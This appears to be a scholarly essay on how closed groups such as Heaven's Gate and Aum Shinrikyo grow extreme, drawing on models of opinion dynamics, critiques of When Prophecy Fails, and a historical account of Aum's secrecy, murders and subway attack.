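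Nguyen's invented leader closely resembles Applewhite, but he isn't evidence about Heaven's Gate, and Nguyen says his argument doesn't depend on whether cults really work this way. The case for calling Heaven's Gate an echo chamber has to rest on the group's teachings and rules, which support it well. The ban on newspapers created a bubble, and the teaching about Luciferians gave members a reason to distrust any outside information that still reached them. It may also have mattered that members were isolated before they had more contact with outsiders. Nguyen describes a teenager, raised in an echo chamber, who later reads widely and checks her sources carefully, but judges each new source by what she already believes. The Heaven's Gate members who returned to public life in the 1990s had spent more than a decade hearing mostly Nettles and Applewhite. They were adults who had chosen to join,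 though, so the parallel with the teenager is loose.

Nguyen also explains why a house full of people who agree is weak evidence that they are right. If a guru's followers repeat whatever she says, a hundred of them count as one witness, much as a hundred copies of a newspaper count as one report. Check partners repeated Applewhite's views in the same way, so a member who took a worry to her partner heard his answer again, though it may well have felt like a second opinion.

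Nguyen thinks trust can work. He cites Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement. At college, a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust him and, over several years, rebuilt his beliefs. One case proves little, but it suggests that a Heaven's Gate member would have needed a trusted friend outside the group. Customers of a web design business don't usually become close friends with their designers, and the group's rules had told members to give up friendships and socialising.

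### From rising in the body to leaving it

The group's first advertisement, in 1975, made a prediction that anyone could check. Within months, two people would return to the level above human "literally (physically)", in a spacecraft. The pair also expected a "demonstration" that would prove the existence of extraterrestrials. They called the group Human Individual Metamorphosis and believed that a living person would change into a higher kind of being and board the craft.

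Months passed and no spacecraft came. The leaders withdrew from public view, and what had looked like a short wait became years of training. The doctrine set no limit on how long the training could last.

Nettles's death in 1985 was harder to absorb, because she left a body behind. If people could only reach the Next Level alive, then Nettles, the senior of the two leaders, had failed. Applewhite began lecturing beside an empty white chair that he believed she still occupied in spirit. He explained that she had gone ahead without her body. This preserved both her standing and the promise of a physical life in space, because the Next Level would supply new bodies to those who arrived. But it also meant that followers might have to leave their own bodies, which they already called "vehicles", as the person they most admired had done.

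Nettles's death did not make the suicides inevitable. The group continued for twelve more years and was still seeking recruits for most of that time. In 1993 it advertised a "final offer" in *USA Today* and received about twenty replies. Internet users later mocked its postings, and the group wrote that "the weeds have taken over the garden."

A member known as Glnody left a statement, summarised by Wessinger, explaining why the group had not moved abroad. Members ruled out Christian countries because Christians had been the quickest to condemn them, and Muslim countries because the women in the group would face discrimination. They rejected India, Thailand and other Buddhist countries because they thought people there would join. The group had once held 130 meetings to find followers, but it no longer wanted converts, since it was confident that everyone who was ready had already come. By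 Glnody's account, they took the public's indifference as a sign that their work was finished. Glnody wrote this after the group had decided to die, so it may be tidier than what anyone would have said in 1993.

Applewhite also redefined "suicide", the word for what the group was planning. He taught that its true meaning was to turn against the Next Level when it was being offered.

### The comet and the telescope

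Comet Hale-Bopp was due to make its closest approach in the spring of 1997. Applewhite taught that the Earth was near the end of a 6,000-year life, and 1997 fell roughly 2,000 years after the date he gave for the birth of Jesus. The rumour that something was travelling behind the comet came from outside the group. In November 1996 an amateur astronomer, Chuck Shramek, told a late-night radio audience that he had photographed an object near it, and professional astronomers soon identified the object as a star. Both claims were public. The group therefore gave weight to some outside sources but not others, since it accepted a rumour that suited its teaching and ignored the correction.

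According to a well-known story, members bought a telescope to look for the spacecraft and returned it because they couldn't see one. The story holds up better than most of its kind. The Spokesman-Review's *Cult Returned Telescope That Didn't Show Ufo*, a reprint of a New York Daily News report, names the shop and two of its staff. Applewhite and a follower, John Craig, paid $3,645 for a computerised telescope on 30 January 1997 and asked for a refund on 7 February. One employee, Mike Fowler, recalled them saying they had found the comet but couldn't see anything following it. The manager, Penny Hauck, remembered them concluding that the telescope was "not going to suit our needs". They then bought binoculars at another shop, where they said they preferred the view. The Irish Times' *Cult bought telescope* gives the same price and purchase date and credits the San Diego Union-Tribune.

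The staff spoke to reporters after the deaths, when there was an audience for funny stories about the group, and the newspapers may not have reported the story independently. But the named witnesses, price and dates make the purchase and return credible. The two men's reasoning is less certain because we have only the shop staff's recollection of it.

Heaven's Gate members bought a telescope to look for the spacecraft they believed was following the Hale-Bopp comet, which may have been the group's most direct attempt to test its belief. When they didn't see one, they returned the telescope and kept the belief. Their website said it was irrelevant whether the comet had a companion, because the comet's arrival was the sign they had been waiting for. They would have taken a sighting as confirmation, but they treated the failure to see a spacecraft as a fault in the telescope.

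### *When Prophecy Fails*

For decades, readers who wanted to know how a belief survives this kind of failure read *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from space. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said flying saucers would rescue believers before it came. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

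Festinger and his colleagues hypothesized that people who were deeply committed to a belief, and who had other believers around them, would keep it after events proved it false. They would also recruit harder, because each new convert would ease the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradicted, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance. In the book, this happened when neither the flood nor the saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now began to contact them.

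The evidence in *When Prophecy Fails* is much weaker than it looked. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to compare the published story with the researchers' own notes. The book's argument depends on a group that recruited little at first and energetically later. But Martin's chief follower, the doctor Charles Laughead, had been spreading her predictions for months. The book says that apparently none of the editors who received his first announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The book also treats two similar incidents differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots, which the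 book counts as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, which it presents as an example of energetic recruiting.

The researchers also interfered. They were in a good position to act as an external check, but some of them told the group what it already believed. Martin believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead said that he had given up almost everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." His speech seemed to prove the theory. Riecken went back inside and declared that his faith was restored, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Riecken wrote in his notes that he had "precipitated"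 the scene in the house. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream about a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

Although Riecken prompted Laughead's speech, it is still some evidence of how difficult it was to leave the group, because Laughead really had lost his job at Michigan State University over his preaching.

The group broke up after the prediction failed. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin went on to teach as Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defense of the 1954 prediction or the cancelled flood in twenty-four volumes of her later teachings. He concludes that every major claim in the book is false.

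That goes a little too far. Kelly accepts that members kept up the new message for several days, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. His argument about later years rests mostly on what people did not write. Martin also kept a version of the old teaching, without the date. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, by Melton, opens with a message she produced in 1985 that warns of raging floods and promises that obedient servants will come to no harm. Kelly reads Laughead's remark about spirits as backing down, but it is also the kind of reinterpretation Melton's title refers to, in which believers move a failed event from the physical world to the spiritual one. Applewhite did something similar when Nettles died.

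The claim that failed prophecies increase recruiting has fared worst. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. None found an increase, and failed predictions reduced the Witnesses' recruiting. Whether groups usually survive a failed prophecy is less settled. Melton and the sociologist Lorne Dawson, reviewing many cases, thought that they often do. In a separate review, Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than those that dissolved, and that two of Melton's five examples of survival fell apart at once and a third lost many members. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on any of these groups, since psychologists have tested it mainly in laboratories.

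Heaven's Gate survived its failed prophecies, but not in the way Festinger and his colleagues predicted. When no spacecraft arrived in 1975, half the members left, and the leaders soon stopped recruiting. About six years passed between Nettles's death and the "last call" to the public. By 1997 the group had shrunk to about a fifth of its peak size. It persisted partly by reinterpreting the failures and partly because people who would have objected to the reinterpretation had left.

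## How views grow more extreme when no outside view counts

Heaven's Gate held on to its belief through repeated failures, but persistence alone doesn't explain the deaths. We also have to explain escalation towards a more dangerous belief, in which members come to accept something they would have refused a few years earlier. In the simplest mathematical model of a closed group, escalation doesn't happen just because members hear only each other, although people often assume it does.

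### A group that only averages

The statistician Morris DeGroot set out the model in 1974. Each member's view is a number, and each member gives a weight to every view in the group, including her own. Each member's weights are non-negative and add up to one. In every round, each member replaces her view with the weighted average of everyone's views from the round before.

If three members hold views at 2, 4 and 9 on a scale of extremity and give all three views equal weight, they reach 5 in one round and stay there. If each of them gives 60 per cent of the weight to the view at 9 and 20 per cent to each of the others, they settle at 6.6. Other weights lead to other end points, but no view ever rises above 9, however long the group talks, because an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it.

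People tend to stay attached to the view they started with. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) uses a version of the averaging model in which each member keeps giving some weight to her starting view, so the group may never agree. Every final view is still a weighted average of the starting views, so none can be more extreme than the most extreme starting view.

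Isolation alone can bring a group's members into agreement. If they trust the most extreme member most, they may all adopt his views, but this cannot make the group more extreme than he is. Isolation alone therefore doesn't explain why the leaders' own views changed, and neither Applewhite nor Asahara began with the doctrine his group ended with.

### A leader who stays one step ahead

Views can grow more extreme without limit if someone always asks for slightly more than the others currently accept. Suppose a group's members start at 0 on a scale of extremity, the same position as everyone outside the group. Their leader always stays 0.1 ahead of them, and they give his view a weight of 0.2, so they move 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 towards him in each round. He then moves ahead by the same amount, so their views keep rising by 0.02 every round.

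Now suppose members also give outsiders, who stay at 0, a weight of 0.05. The outsiders' pull is zero at the start and grows as members move away from them. When members reach 0.4, it is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 a round, which cancels the leader's pull of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The group stops there, although its members give the leader four times as much weight as they give outsiders.

| Rounds | No outside weight | Outside weight 0.01 | Outside weight 0.05 |
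|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| Limit | none | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Views grow without limit only if the outside view has a weight of exactly zero, but a very small weight may be no better in practice. If members would start killing at a view of 1, an outside weight of 0.01 would delay the killing by about twenty rounds but not prevent it. The early rows are nearly the same in all three columns, so someone watching the group for ten rounds could hardly tell whether its views would stop growing more extreme.

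The example also assumes that members keep listening to outsiders, however strange they come to seem. Suppose instead that members ignore anyone whose view is more than 0.3 from their own. With an outside weight of 0.05, members pass 0.3 in the 28th round and stop listening to outsiders, whose views then no longer limit how extreme the group becomes. With slightly more trust in outsiders, a weight of 0.07, the group would have stopped at about 0.29 and gone on listening indefinitely.

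Baurmann, Betz and Cramm (2018) simulate this loss of trust in *Führer befiehl, wir folgen dir!* (a Nazi slogan, roughly "Leader, command and we will follow"). Their group has ten people. Nine hold moderate views, between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tenth, the future leader, holds a view of 0.9 and trusts only himself. Each of the others trusts anyone whose view is within 0.33 of her own and whom she rates at least as competent as herself. In each round, she adopts the average view of the people she trusts and the average of their opinions about who is competent.

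At first only one moderate, at 0.6, is close enough to the leader to trust him. She moves towards his view and draws two friends after her, until they are close enough to trust him too. They then adopt his low opinion of outsiders. By the sixth round none of the three trusts anyone in the mainstream, and they end up sharing his view, which two of them had at first found too implausible to consider.

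Baurmann and his colleagues then reran the simulation with one change, making the third follower also trust a member of the mainstream from the start. No extremist group formed. Two of the followers trusted the leader only briefly, and the friend who had first trusted him ended up with a view between his and the majority's. In another pair of runs, they removed the leader of a group that was already extreme. The group survived when its members trusted nobody outside it, because a successor was in place, but it dissolved when two of them also trusted a loner with a milder view.

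The researchers chose the starting points for these four runs and offer the model as a source of hypotheses, so we can't learn from it how often one outside friendship would rescue a real group. The limit on averaging still holds, since nobody ends up beyond the leader's 0.9. The model adds a way for the weight given to outside views to fall to zero without any censorship.

Talk of death in Peoples Temple advanced in steps, from a proposal to the leadership to rehearsals for the whole settlement. But outsiders' actions set off most of the white nights, whereas the leader in the example moves at a steady pace for no reason. A leader may escalate because he learns little from a test of loyalty once everyone passes it, so he needs a harder one.

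### Group polarization

A group's views may also shift without a leader. In 1961 James Stoner, then a master's student, studied "choice dilemmas", which typically ask how likely a risky option with a high payoff must be to succeed before people would prefer it to a safer one. He found that groups accepted more risk than individuals did. *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 2011) describes the many studies that followed on this "risky shift" and distinguishes two terms that are often confused. A choice shift is any difference between a group's average view before and after discussion. Group polarization is a shift in the direction the group already leaned, so a cautious group that becomes more cautious has also polarized.

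Psychologists have offered two main explanations, and EBSCO's *Group Polarization* notes that both may be right. One is social comparison, in which people notice where the others stand and want to be at least as far along in the direction the group approves of. The other concerns the arguments people hear. Suppose three members each know two different arguments for a plan and the same one against it. After they talk, each knows six arguments for and still only one against, so all three have good reason to be more confident than any of them was before, even though nobody has lied or applied pressure. Under either explanation, all the members can end up with views more extreme than anyone held at the start, which could not happen if they simply averaged their views.

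A closed group makes one-sided discussion worse because nobody arrives with further arguments against the group's views, and members may not notice that these are missing. The psychologist Dunning argues that people often cannot tell when they lack expertise, so they act on ignorance without realising it.

The sociologist Friedkin offered a different account in a paper also called *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (1999). Psychologists had looked for a cause in the group as a whole, such as a norm or a pool of arguments. Friedkin argued that choice shifts come from the unequal influence that members gain over one another during discussion. Suppose three members stand at 40 and one at 80, for an average of 50. If the member at 80 has half of all the influence and the others share the rest equally, the group settles at 60, a shift of ten points produced only by weighted averaging. If the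 influential member had stood at 10, the group would have shifted the other way, so unequal influence explains polarization only where the influential people are also the more extreme ones.

Friedkin and his colleagues later tested the idea on 120 students in 30 groups of four. Each group discussed 15 choice dilemmas, which made 450 discussions. Before and after each discussion, the students privately wrote down the odds they would accept, from 0 to 100. Afterwards, each student also divided 100 points among the members, including herself, to show how much each had influenced her final view. The median discussion took 11 minutes. On average, the lowest and highest starting views in a group were 48 points apart. About 37 per cent of discussions ended in disagreement, 32 per cent in agreement on a view that one member had held at the start, and 31 per cent in a compromise.

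Friedkin and colleagues used the points to predict each student's final view, and their predictions correlated with the actual final views at 0.87. The correlation for changes in view was 0.81. This is a good fit for a model of human conversation, but the students gave out the points after they had settled on their final views. Some may have chosen points to fit those views, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance would be.

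Students who had influenced the discussion of earlier dilemmas listened less in later ones, and this result is more relevant to closed groups. The effect also grew over time. Early on, a student whose average past influence was 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) gave her own opinion about 0.05 more weight in the next discussion. By the end, a student with the same difference in influence gave it about 0.17 more. When the researchers simulated this process over many issues, one member usually stopped listening altogether, the others stopped resisting, and the group adopted whatever that member had thought at the start.

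The student groups drifted in that direction but did not get there. Friedkin and colleagues expect the drift mainly in groups that value agreement and treat failure to agree as a social problem, which describes Heaven's Gate and its check partners well. But the students were strangers who discussed hypothetical choices for a few hours and were free to go home afterwards. The experiment is also better evidence about who wins arguments than about whether the winners are extreme.

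Many models of opinion produce a shift towards extremes only by assuming that people with extreme views are harder to persuade. *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics*, a conference abstract, presents a model in which the shift appears without this assumption.

### When the moderates leave

A group can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind if its most moderate members leave. Suppose ten members each hold a different view on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most extreme. Their average is 5.5. If the three most moderate members leave, the average of the other seven is 7. If those seven then talk until they agree, giving each other's views equal weight, they will settle at 7, and anyone who finds that too extreme may leave next.

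*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* contrasts its explanation of growing fanaticism with the theory of cognitive dissonance. The name comes from a method physicists use to cool a gas by letting its most energetic atoms escape. In the usual reading of cognitive dissonance, a group becomes more fanatical after a failed prophecy because its members do. But if the doubters leave, the group becomes more fanatical on average even though the remaining members' beliefs haven't changed. This explanation assumes much less about psychology, and it fits the departures from Heaven's Gate in 1975. However, the essay takes for granted that belief often grows stronger after a failure, and the evidence for that is poor. Departures can also raise the average level of fanaticism in a group that is falling apart.

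The members who leave are the ones most likely to have objected to the group's next proposal, and they often have friends outside. When they go, outside views lose much of their influence on the group.

Leaders may drive moderates out on purpose. In *Radicalisation*, the economists Carvalho and Sacks (2023) model an organisation that decides how much time members must give to its activities. Radicals get more out of those activities than moderates do, so if the organisation demands enough time, only radicals will join. The group shrinks at first, but members' children spend most of their time among radicals and grow up radical. Over the generations, these radicals influence the wider population from which the group recruits, and the group ends up larger and more extreme than before.

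This result requires moderates and radicals to be sufficiently intolerant of each other's ways, and in the basic model there usually have to be enough radicals to begin with. It also takes generations. By 1997 Heaven's Gate was a household of 39 adults who had given up their families, so the second half of the mechanism doesn't fit that group at all, though the first half fits fairly well. Carvalho and Sacks use "radical" for people who want a great deal of involvement, and say such people need not be violent.

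### Doubters who stay

People who have doubts, and would even be happier elsewhere, will still stay if they would lose more by leaving than they would gain. Leaving may mean losing money or a passport, or facing physical danger, as it did for Jonestown's defectors. Often it means losing other people, which can make leaving hard even when no one is physically confined. Cardiff University's series *Extremism and the Good Life* describes Megan Phelps-Roper, once a rising figure in the fundamentalist Westboro Baptist Church in the United States, who wrote that she lost almost everyone she had ever loved when she left. The series borrows the term "ethical costs" from the philosopher Jennifer Morton for losses of this kind, because what the person gives up really was a valuable part of her life.

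When leaving is hard, moderates stay in the group, but they protect it from becoming more extreme only if they speak. Suppose that, of the ten members in the earlier example, the three lowest stay but say nothing, because dissent is dangerous or because they don't want to lose their friends. The other members hear only views from 4 to 10, which average 7, just as if the three had left. If everyone, including the silent three, moves towards what they hear, the group settles at 7.

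Doubters who stay silent have the same effect on what the group believes about itself as doubters who leave, but the silent ones are still present when the group ends. Many doubters had left Heaven's Gate before the end, whereas many at Jonestown were still there on the last day. Silence is also easier to reverse than departure. If the three doubters learn about one another, the average view that members hear can drop from 7 to 5.5 in an afternoon, so leaders have a strong reason to keep doubters from finding each other.

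Leaving tends to get harder over time. After fifteen years inside, a member has fewer friends outside, more dated skills and more to explain. Outsiders can make leaving harder still. In an extension of their model, Carvalho and Sacks suppose that the wider society starts to discriminate against everyone associated with a group because of its most extreme members. Life outside then becomes less attractive, so the organisation can demand more of its members without losing them, and it becomes more extreme.

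### Hardin's "crippled epistemology"

None of the mechanisms described so far requires anyone to be stupid or mad. The political scientist Russell Hardin made this point central to his theory. Bend Bulletin's *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012), a newspaper column about his work, reports his view that many extremists are neither unintelligent nor insane, but hear only from a few sources that support what they already believe. Hardin (2002) named this condition in *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism*. "Epistemology" usually means the theory of knowledge, but here it means the way someone comes to know things, which is crippled when it depends on so few sources.

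Hardin argues that we accept most claims from people we trust because checking them ourselves isn't worth the time and effort. Almost nobody who believes that the Moon causes the tides, for example, has worked it out. Hardin thinks that people pick up extreme beliefs in the same way, and that a belief that looks bizarre from outside won't seem odd to a member when it is "held by everyone I know". Baurmann and colleagues draw three conditions for this from his work: isolation from people who think differently, whether or not the group chose it; pressure that makes less committed members leave; and leaders whom members treat as authorities on what is true.

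During the Covid lockdowns, the philosopher Levy changed his mind and concluded that rational people who respond appropriately to their evidence can end up with bad beliefs. Baurmann (2007) develops the argument in *Rational Fundamentalism?* by asking why an ordinary person is right to trust science. She cannot judge a physicist's calculations, but she can see that aeroplanes fly and that medicine cures people, and she hears the same from many others who have no reason to lie to her, including some she knows well. If she loses this wide circle of acquaintances and has good reason to distrust everyone outside her group, she will arrive at badly wrong beliefs by following the same rule as before, which is to believe those who have earned her trust. Baurmann calls the result a "fundamentalist equilibrium", because distrust of outsiders keeps members apart from them, which protects the beliefs,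 which in turn justify the distrust.

Members of such a group also lack a check that people who rely on science have. Patients would notice if medicine stopped working, but Applewhite's followers had no similar way to find out whether a dead woman had reached the Next Level.

Baurmann limits his claim to ordinary members, not leaders, and says that one has to check in each case how far the conditions apply. They apply well to beliefs that Jonestown's residents could not check, such as the one about American concentration camps. They apply less well to Heaven's Gate, whose members had grown up among people who didn't believe in the Luciferians and chose as adults to stop listening to them. Someone may reason well from what she has heard and still have been unreasonable in deciding to hear nothing else. Hardin can reply that a member also made this decision on the advice of people she trusted.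 But at some point she must have begun to trust Applewhite over her family, and the theory doesn't explain why she did when most of the people at his meetings didn't join him.

### Fear, force and doctrine

All these models describe people by the views they hold, but people at Jonestown often hid their views. Edith Roller joined the queue to die despite her doubts, and an averaging model would have to count her as a believer or leave her out. Fear can change how a whole group behaves without changing its members' views. In that case, more outside information would change little, because the members already doubt what they are doing.

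Force matters even more. The children who died at Jonestown had no views for a model to average, and the armed guards around the pavilion could compel people who weren't persuaded. A model of opinion can help to explain why the guards were willing to take part and why many parents obeyed, but it doesn't explain the deaths of people who were poisoned against their will.

A single scale of extremity leaves out doctrine because it cannot show what people become more extreme about. A group that grows more devoted to fasting or silence may end up with members who are very thin or rarely speak. The four groups moved towards death partly because of their catastrophic millennialism. Hardin opens his essay with Jeremy Bentham's explanation that religious fanatics are so persistent because their conscience urges them to do harm, whereas most people who are tempted to do harm have a conscience that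 may stop them. A mother who thinks that soldiers are coming to torture her children, and that death will spare them, will feel her love for them as a reason to kill them.

People also respond differently to the same information. Cassam (2021), in *The Vices and Virtues of Extremism*, develops the notion of an extremist mindset, which explains extremism partly by how a person thinks. No one could have predicted that Deborah Layton Blakey would flee and Carolyn Layton would stay just from knowing what the two women had heard.

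## Secrecy between levels of a group: Aum Shinrikyo

In an averaging model, every member has a view about what the group is doing. Most members of Aum Shinrikyo had no view about its murders because they didn't know about them, even though they lived in a country with a free press and many had a good education. Between 1989 and 1995, a small number of members killed people and built weapons, while thousands of others practised yoga, paid for courses and tried to recruit new followers.

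### Lay members, renunciants and ministers

In the spring of 1995 Aum claimed about 10,000 followers in Japan. Most were lay members who lived outside its communes. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) describes the ceremonies the group offered them for births, weddings and ancestors, and the ranks it gave those who made progress in their practice. Aum also staged dance operettas and invited the public. Lay members could read everything the newspapers printed about Aum, but their knowledge of life inside it probably came from Asahara's books and the staff at their local centres.

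Just over 1,100 people lived in the communes as renunciants, three quarters of them in their twenties or thirties. According to Wessinger, they gave Aum all their property, cut off contact with their families and pledged devotion to Asahara, and Aum raised their children apart from them. Giving up their property made it harder to leave, but cutting off their families did more to limit what they heard, because parents are the outsiders most likely to notice that a son or daughter has changed and to keep asking why. Some renunciants lived near the secret laboratories and could see something odd was going on, but when they asked about it, they were told to get back to work.

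Ties between members were also weak. Shimazono points out that a leader's authority is limited when branches of a group run themselves, or when members have a way to make their opinions count. Aum had neither, and its practices turned each member's attention inward. In one exercise, members spent days in solitary confinement watching videos of Asahara's talks. In another, they repeated a pledge of loyalty to him for sixteen to twenty hours a day.

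Lifton's definition of milieu control includes control of a person's inner dialogue, and Aum tried to do this directly. A pamphlet for new members gave them a passage to listen to on tape that repeated the sentence "My doubts are illusions caused by earthly desire." If their doubts continued, they were to leave them alone or chant. Members of Heaven's Gate took their doubts to a partner, but an Aum member who followed these instructions dealt with doubts alone, and other members did not learn of them.

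Asahara's senior disciples were mostly young and well educated. Aum's chief chemist had a master's degree and had reportedly joined because its laboratories were better than his university's. In June 1994 Asahara appointed such people, whose average age was thirty-two, as ministers in a future government. Not every minister necessarily knew about the murders, but the disciples who did know had more contact with the outside world than almost anyone else in Aum. They travelled to Russia, the United States and Australia, and one did research in American libraries. They still got no outside opinion of what they were doing, because they could discuss it only with other disciples who shared their view of Asahara. In a 1990 interview, Aoyama Yoshinobu, a lawyer who later became Aum's "minister of justice", said that everything in this world was transient and that "only the Guru's love is real".

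### From a concealed death to the subway

In 1988 a follower named Majima died while other members were immersing him in cold water, one of the harsh exercises that Asahara prescribed. Aum was seeking registration as a religious corporation, and its leaders concealed the death. Any unhappy member who knew about the death was then a danger to them.

One of those members, 25-year-old Taguchi Shuji, was frightened by Majima's death and wanted to leave. He also criticised Aum's beliefs openly and refused when Asahara prescribed cold water for him too. In February 1989 other members killed him on Asahara's orders. Majima's death was probably unintended, but it gave the leaders their reason for killing Taguchi.

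In the summer of 1989, parents of renunciants complained to the Tokyo authorities, who at first refused to register Aum. Its members protested and took legal action, and the authorities registered it on 25 August. In October the magazine *Sunday Mainichi* began a series of seven articles on Aum's fundraising and the families it had divided. Through the articles, the families got in touch with one another and formed a victims' society.

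Aum sold Asahara's blood to followers for more than 3,000 dollars a vial, saying that Kyoto University had tested it and found unique DNA. Sakamoto Tsutsumi, the families' lawyer, discovered that the university had done no such test and was about to make this public. He had also recorded an interview with the Tokyo Broadcasting System, which let Aum members watch it before broadcast. In early November a group of disciples went to his flat in Yokohama at night and killed him, his wife and their fourteen-month-old son. Even a false claim about a blood test mattered, because Asahara's followers believed that he could not be wrong and that their salvation depended on him. Sakamoto might also have found out about Majima and Taguchi if he had kept asking questions.

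Aum's leaders had already decided in July 1989 to run for parliament. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 others stood for the Lower House, and all lost, Asahara with 1,783 votes. His supporters had campaigned in masks of his face, singing a song made up largely of his name, and the press ridiculed them long after the vote. In April he took some 1,270 people to the island of Ishigaki, where he announced that Aum would no longer try to save everyone and would instead prepare its own members to survive Armageddon in communes with shelters. Many of those present became renunciants. Hundreds of reporters had followed the group, and some asked whether it was planning mass suicide.

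The election was the closest Aum came to asking the public for its opinion, and the leaders treated their defeat as evidence about the public. The defeat cannot explain how the killing started, because four people had already been murdered. But it made further killing easier, because the leaders now saw anyone who had rejected Asahara as beyond saving.

According to Wessinger, the leaders turned to weapons because Asahara had prophesied a war and a Buddha's prophecies had to come true. In 1987 he had said that disaster could be averted if 30,000 people became renunciants. Between 1986 and 1990, 537 people did so, a pace at which the goal would have taken about 280 years. Only 43 more followed in 1991 and 1992. Asahara moved Armageddon forward from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995. Another 524 people renounced between January 1993 and the summer of 1994, so the earlier dates may have helped recruitment,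 but they also left his scientists less time to develop weapons.

The weapons work caused accidents, and the leaders had to explain them to people who lived next to the laboratories. From late 1993 Asahara and Aum's publications claimed that enemies, including the American and Japanese governments, were attacking the communes with poison gas. Wessinger thinks some of these claims were meant to cover up Aum's own leaks. If she is right, renunciants who fell ill could reasonably take what they had felt and smelled as evidence that Asahara was telling the truth about Aum's enemies, because they didn't know the gas came from Aum.

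In June 1994 three judges in the city of Matsumoto were about to decide a lawsuit over land Aum had tried to buy. Asahara swore in about a hundred leaders as his government at a restaurant Aum owned in Tokyo, and some of them left immediately afterwards to prepare an attack. On the night of 27 June they released sarin near the judges' homes, and the court postponed the case.

Meanwhile, Aum had more and more people to keep quiet. In January 1994 two former members broke into the headquarters at Kamikuishiki to rescue the sick mother of one of them. Asahara told her son to kill his companion or die himself. The son obeyed, and Asahara let him go. The murder gave the son a reason to avoid the police. About 25 people left Aum that year, and Niimi Tomomitsu, the head of security, formed a team to stop others. The team kidnapped people who had left, locked them up and drugged them.

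On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported a link between the Matsumoto attack and a gas leak near Kamikuishiki. Asahara ordered his followers to destroy their stock of sarin, and they disguised the production building as a temple. On 28 February members abducted Kariya Kiyoshi, who was hiding his sister after she left Aum, and he died while they were interrogating him. Around 17 March the police leaked to journalists that they would raid Aum on 20 March. That morning five members released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

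### Killing as a kindness

Tibetan Buddhists use the word *poa* for the transfer of a person's consciousness at death. Aum's lay members knew it from the group's funeral service, the "Poa System", but in the inner circle it also came to mean killing.

Asahara based the second meaning on karma, the belief that a person's actions determine his next birth. He taught that people who rejected the guru were building up bad karma and would be reborn as animals or in hell, and that the longer they lived, the worse their rebirth would be. An enlightened person could see when someone was headed for such a rebirth. If he had that person killed, he took on the bad karma himself, and the victim was reborn in a higher world. Asahara admitted that an ordinary observer would call this murder, but said that to someone with true wisdom it was "a splendid poa".

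Nobody could check any part of the argument for killing, because supposedly only Asahara could see a person's karma and the supposed benefit to the victim came after death. The argument also applied to anyone who rejected him, so there was no limit on who could be killed.

The doctrine seems to have developed alongside the killings. Wessinger calls Taguchi's murder in February 1989 the first killing that Asahara's followers carried out as *poa*. Shimazono finds that "Tantra Vajrayana", the branch of teaching to which Asahara assigned *poa*, first appeared in Aum's vocabulary in 1989 and became more important after 1990. This order of events supports Lifton, whose later book on Aum called *poa* "a convenient rationalization for murderous acts" (quoted in *Violence and New Religious Movements*). The leaders already had a practical reason to silence Taguchi, and the doctrine let them think of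 killing him as a kindness.

Even as a rationalisation, the doctrine could affect what members did. Sakamoto's killers included a doctor, and Taguchi's murder had already given the group a way to describe the next one. The doctrine also made it hard for a hesitant disciple to object, because sparing the victim would mean condemning him to hell. Niimi once held a man under scalding water because the man wanted to leave and get married, and the man later died in Aum's hospital. When Niimi told a nurse that the man had "had a lot of bad karma", she was shocked, although she was a follower too. One reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests that more members would have objected if they had known about the violence.

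Shimazono's article is good evidence of how well Aum kept the secret. He is a specialist in Japanese new religions and was writing after the police raids, with a large collection of Aum's publications, yet he could only say that it "would not be surprising" if a notion of this kind had been taught secretly.

At their trials, Asahara's lieutenants said that he had given the orders. He said that he was blind and that they had hidden their actions from him. The layers of secrecy made this defence possible, but the court convicted him.

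### Why outsiders did not stop it

Japan had institutions that should have uncovered these crimes. *Control of Religious Organizations in Japan* cites Article 20 of the constitution, which guarantees freedom of religion to all, and a 1951 law that governs religious corporations. I think these laws are generous.

The same article, *Control of Religious Organizations in Japan*, also quotes the constitution's rule that no religious organisation may exercise political authority. Neither text prevented the police from investigating a murder. But the authorities had abused religious groups before and during the Second World War, and Wessinger says police rarely investigated them or gathered intelligence on them after the war.

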